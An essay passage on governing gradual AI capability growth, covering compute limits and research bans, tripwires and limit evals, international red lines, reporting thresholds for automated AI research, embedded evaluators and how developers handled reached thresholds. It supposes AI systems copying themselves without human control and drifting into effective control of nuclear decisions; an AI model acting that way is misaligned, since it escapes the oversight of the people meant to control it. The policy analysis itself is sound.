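| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

This is why the draft would also ban much research on AI algorithms, its most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues call research bans a bad idea in normal circumstances, but see no other way to keep the limit from gradually weakening. They also worry about sudden improvements. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, as much as about two years of ordinary progress.

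The drawbacks would be large. MIRI has acknowledged that earlier lines would delay some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues add that their plan would give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and give some openings to authoritarian governments. They accept this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that society can adapt to it in time, has little reason to accept a halt that might last decades.

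The agreement would also let its governing council change the limits. A council under commercial pressure could raise them a little at a time, and each increase would look modest compared with the last. Scher and colleagues list conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in AI alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These fixed conditions would be harder to erode than a numerical limit.

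### If-then commitments

A different approach is to let development continue but promise in advance what will happen when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these promises *if-then commitments*. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. Sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more had since joined, and twelve companies had published a policy.

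Karnofsky calls capability X a *tripwire*. The soldiers Altman recommends stand at a definite place, but somebody has to decide whether a model has reached capability X. Karnofsky proposes six candidates: two for chemical and biological weapons (one covering amateurs, the other state programmes), two for cyberattacks, one for mass persuasion and one for automated AI research.

He chose the tripwires partly by the size of the possible harm. Each should mark a capability with a non-trivial chance of leading to more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of leading to more than $10 billion. The capability should also require safeguards that are hard to build. He left out fraud because banks would strengthen their defences after the first cases, before the losses grew too large. This reasoning supports the developers' argument for gradual release when the early harm is small enough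 to learn from.

Karnofsky's remedy for vague tripwires is the *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Once a model passes, no practical test could show that it is harmless, and he says developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability.

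Gradual gains are harder to miss with a limit eval than with a comparison to the last model, because the task stays the same. If ten successive models each get a little further through it, the tenth still either completes it or fails. The test is slow and expensive, though, so developers will probably run cheaper ones most of the time. Karnofsky suggests cheaper tests that a model would have to pass before it could pass the hard one, so that failing them is evidence of safety. Once a model passes them, they no longer provide that evidence, and in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's.

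The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is a proposal for governments to do something similar together. More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments would choose the lines, but the call includes examples, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human control.

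A ban on an act is harder to evade in small steps than a limit on ability, because the act usually happens on a particular day. The ban must still define the act carefully. An AI system could first summarise warnings for the officers who control nuclear weapons, then rank their options, then recommend one that they always accept, without anybody formally giving it control. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit in November left little prospect of meeting the deadline.

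### Reporting fast growth to governments

Scientists from several countries proposed a related rule in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that nobody had said what meaningful approval would require. They held a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper's authors come from both Western and Chinese institutions.

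They set two thresholds. Developers reach the first when going without AI agents would reduce their productivity more than laying off half their software engineers and researchers. The comparison is always with having no agents, so small monthly gains still add up toward the threshold.

The second threshold is reached when AI agents, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power used to train a frontier model, could quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities. These are capabilities that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By then, developers should be quickly telling their own governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or increases. The duty would cover models used only inside a company, which government testers had no way to assess when the threshold was proposed. Governments might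 also need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

Clymer and colleagues thought that growing automation was unlikely to catch developers off guard, and suggested that they track measures such as the share of code that AI writes. But Anthropic later admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after the fact. AI can also write nearly all of a company's code without doubling its pace of progress. A duty to report risks lets the developer decide when a risk has grown enough to mention. A duty to report the measured pace of progress every few months would be harder to avoid, though governments would need to know how each company calculated it.

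Their thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to help researchers and policymakers agree on what to prepare for. Most of the safeguards they recommend would take more than two years to build, so a rule that took effect only once a threshold was crossed would come too late.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

Outsiders who work inside a company can see the steps between releases, as METR did when it found unreleased models at Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's report on endorsements of Amodei's call for a slower pace.

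Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of its Risk Reports. A reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and will receive a nearly complete copy of the report. Anthropic will ask the reviewer to publish an assessment within 30 days, including a judgement on whether the company's cuts to the public version hide anything important. The review is compulsory if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. Anthropic has since declared that threshold met, so the first condition now holds. The company's independent trust can also require a review at any time, but that review may stay private.

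An embedded evaluator can keep its own record of earlier models and compare the newest one with a fixed starting point, which a company in a hurry may not do. But the evaluator can't make the company act on the result, and the company may censor what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did with METR's report. Unless the company has promised what it will do after a bad finding, evaluators can reveal drift without stopping it.

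### What happened when thresholds were reached

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show that the model was safely below a threshold. In May 2025, days after that version of the policy took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI applied the same reasoning when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

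Neither company paused development in these cases, and the rules didn't require it, because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's original policy was stricter. If a model passed a threshold during training, the company would immediately lock down access to it, and its leaders would meet to decide whether to delete it. Anthropic never publicly invoked that provision. When Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, OpenAI didn't carry out the full halt it had promised.

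Thresholds have therefore led developers to add safeguards they had already prepared, but haven't stopped development when safeguards were missing. This may be partly luck, since developers have no reason to stop if their safeguards are ready before a model reaches the threshold. But OpenAI finished defining its safeguards for Critical while it was deciding whether Astra had reached that level, so the timing wasn't independent of the rule.

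### Applying Maass's advice to AI

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass prefers denial and modest punishments to threats of war. He also wants defenders to detect a move quickly and lengthen the time before it becomes permanent.

Much of this applies to AI. Governments can make a capability less useful before anyone has it, for example by repairing important software before models that find its flaws become widely available. Developers can protect their models from theft so that other people don't have copies of a model that has been withdrawn. Both measures matter most in the few months before comparable open-weight models appear.

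A developer is also more likely to act if it has modest responses available. Suppose a halt would cost it 50 and remove all the expected harm from a new model, while stricter monitoring would cost 5 and remove 40 per cent of that harm. If the expected harm is 20, the halt isn't worthwhile, but monitoring prevents 8 of harm for a cost of 5. A developer that plans only for a halt should do nothing until the expected harm passes 50, whereas one that can also choose monitoring should start monitoring at 12.5 and halt at 75. OpenAI behaved roughly like this in August, when it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls.

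The example also shows that once monitoring is available, the developer has less reason to halt and may keep adding modest safeguards while the remaining danger grows. The calculation includes only the harm that the developer counts, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

Maass assumes that defenders know what they are defending. He tells governments to identify where a series of small losses would threaten their core interests. They can do this for forts and naval bases, but nobody can do it for AI without knowing more about where the danger point lies. The punishments he proposes also work only on someone who hopes to gain from each step. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a test, but it can't deter a company from drifting past a danger that testing didn't reveal.

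Maass suggests that a state might answer a small seizure with a fait accompli of its own elsewhere. If the main danger is losing control of AI, a government that followed this advice by speeding up its own AI programme in response to a rival's new model would add to the danger it wanted to prevent. Even chip controls, which limit a rival's capability without adding to the government's own, could push the rival to develop more efficient algorithms, which are much harder to count than chips.
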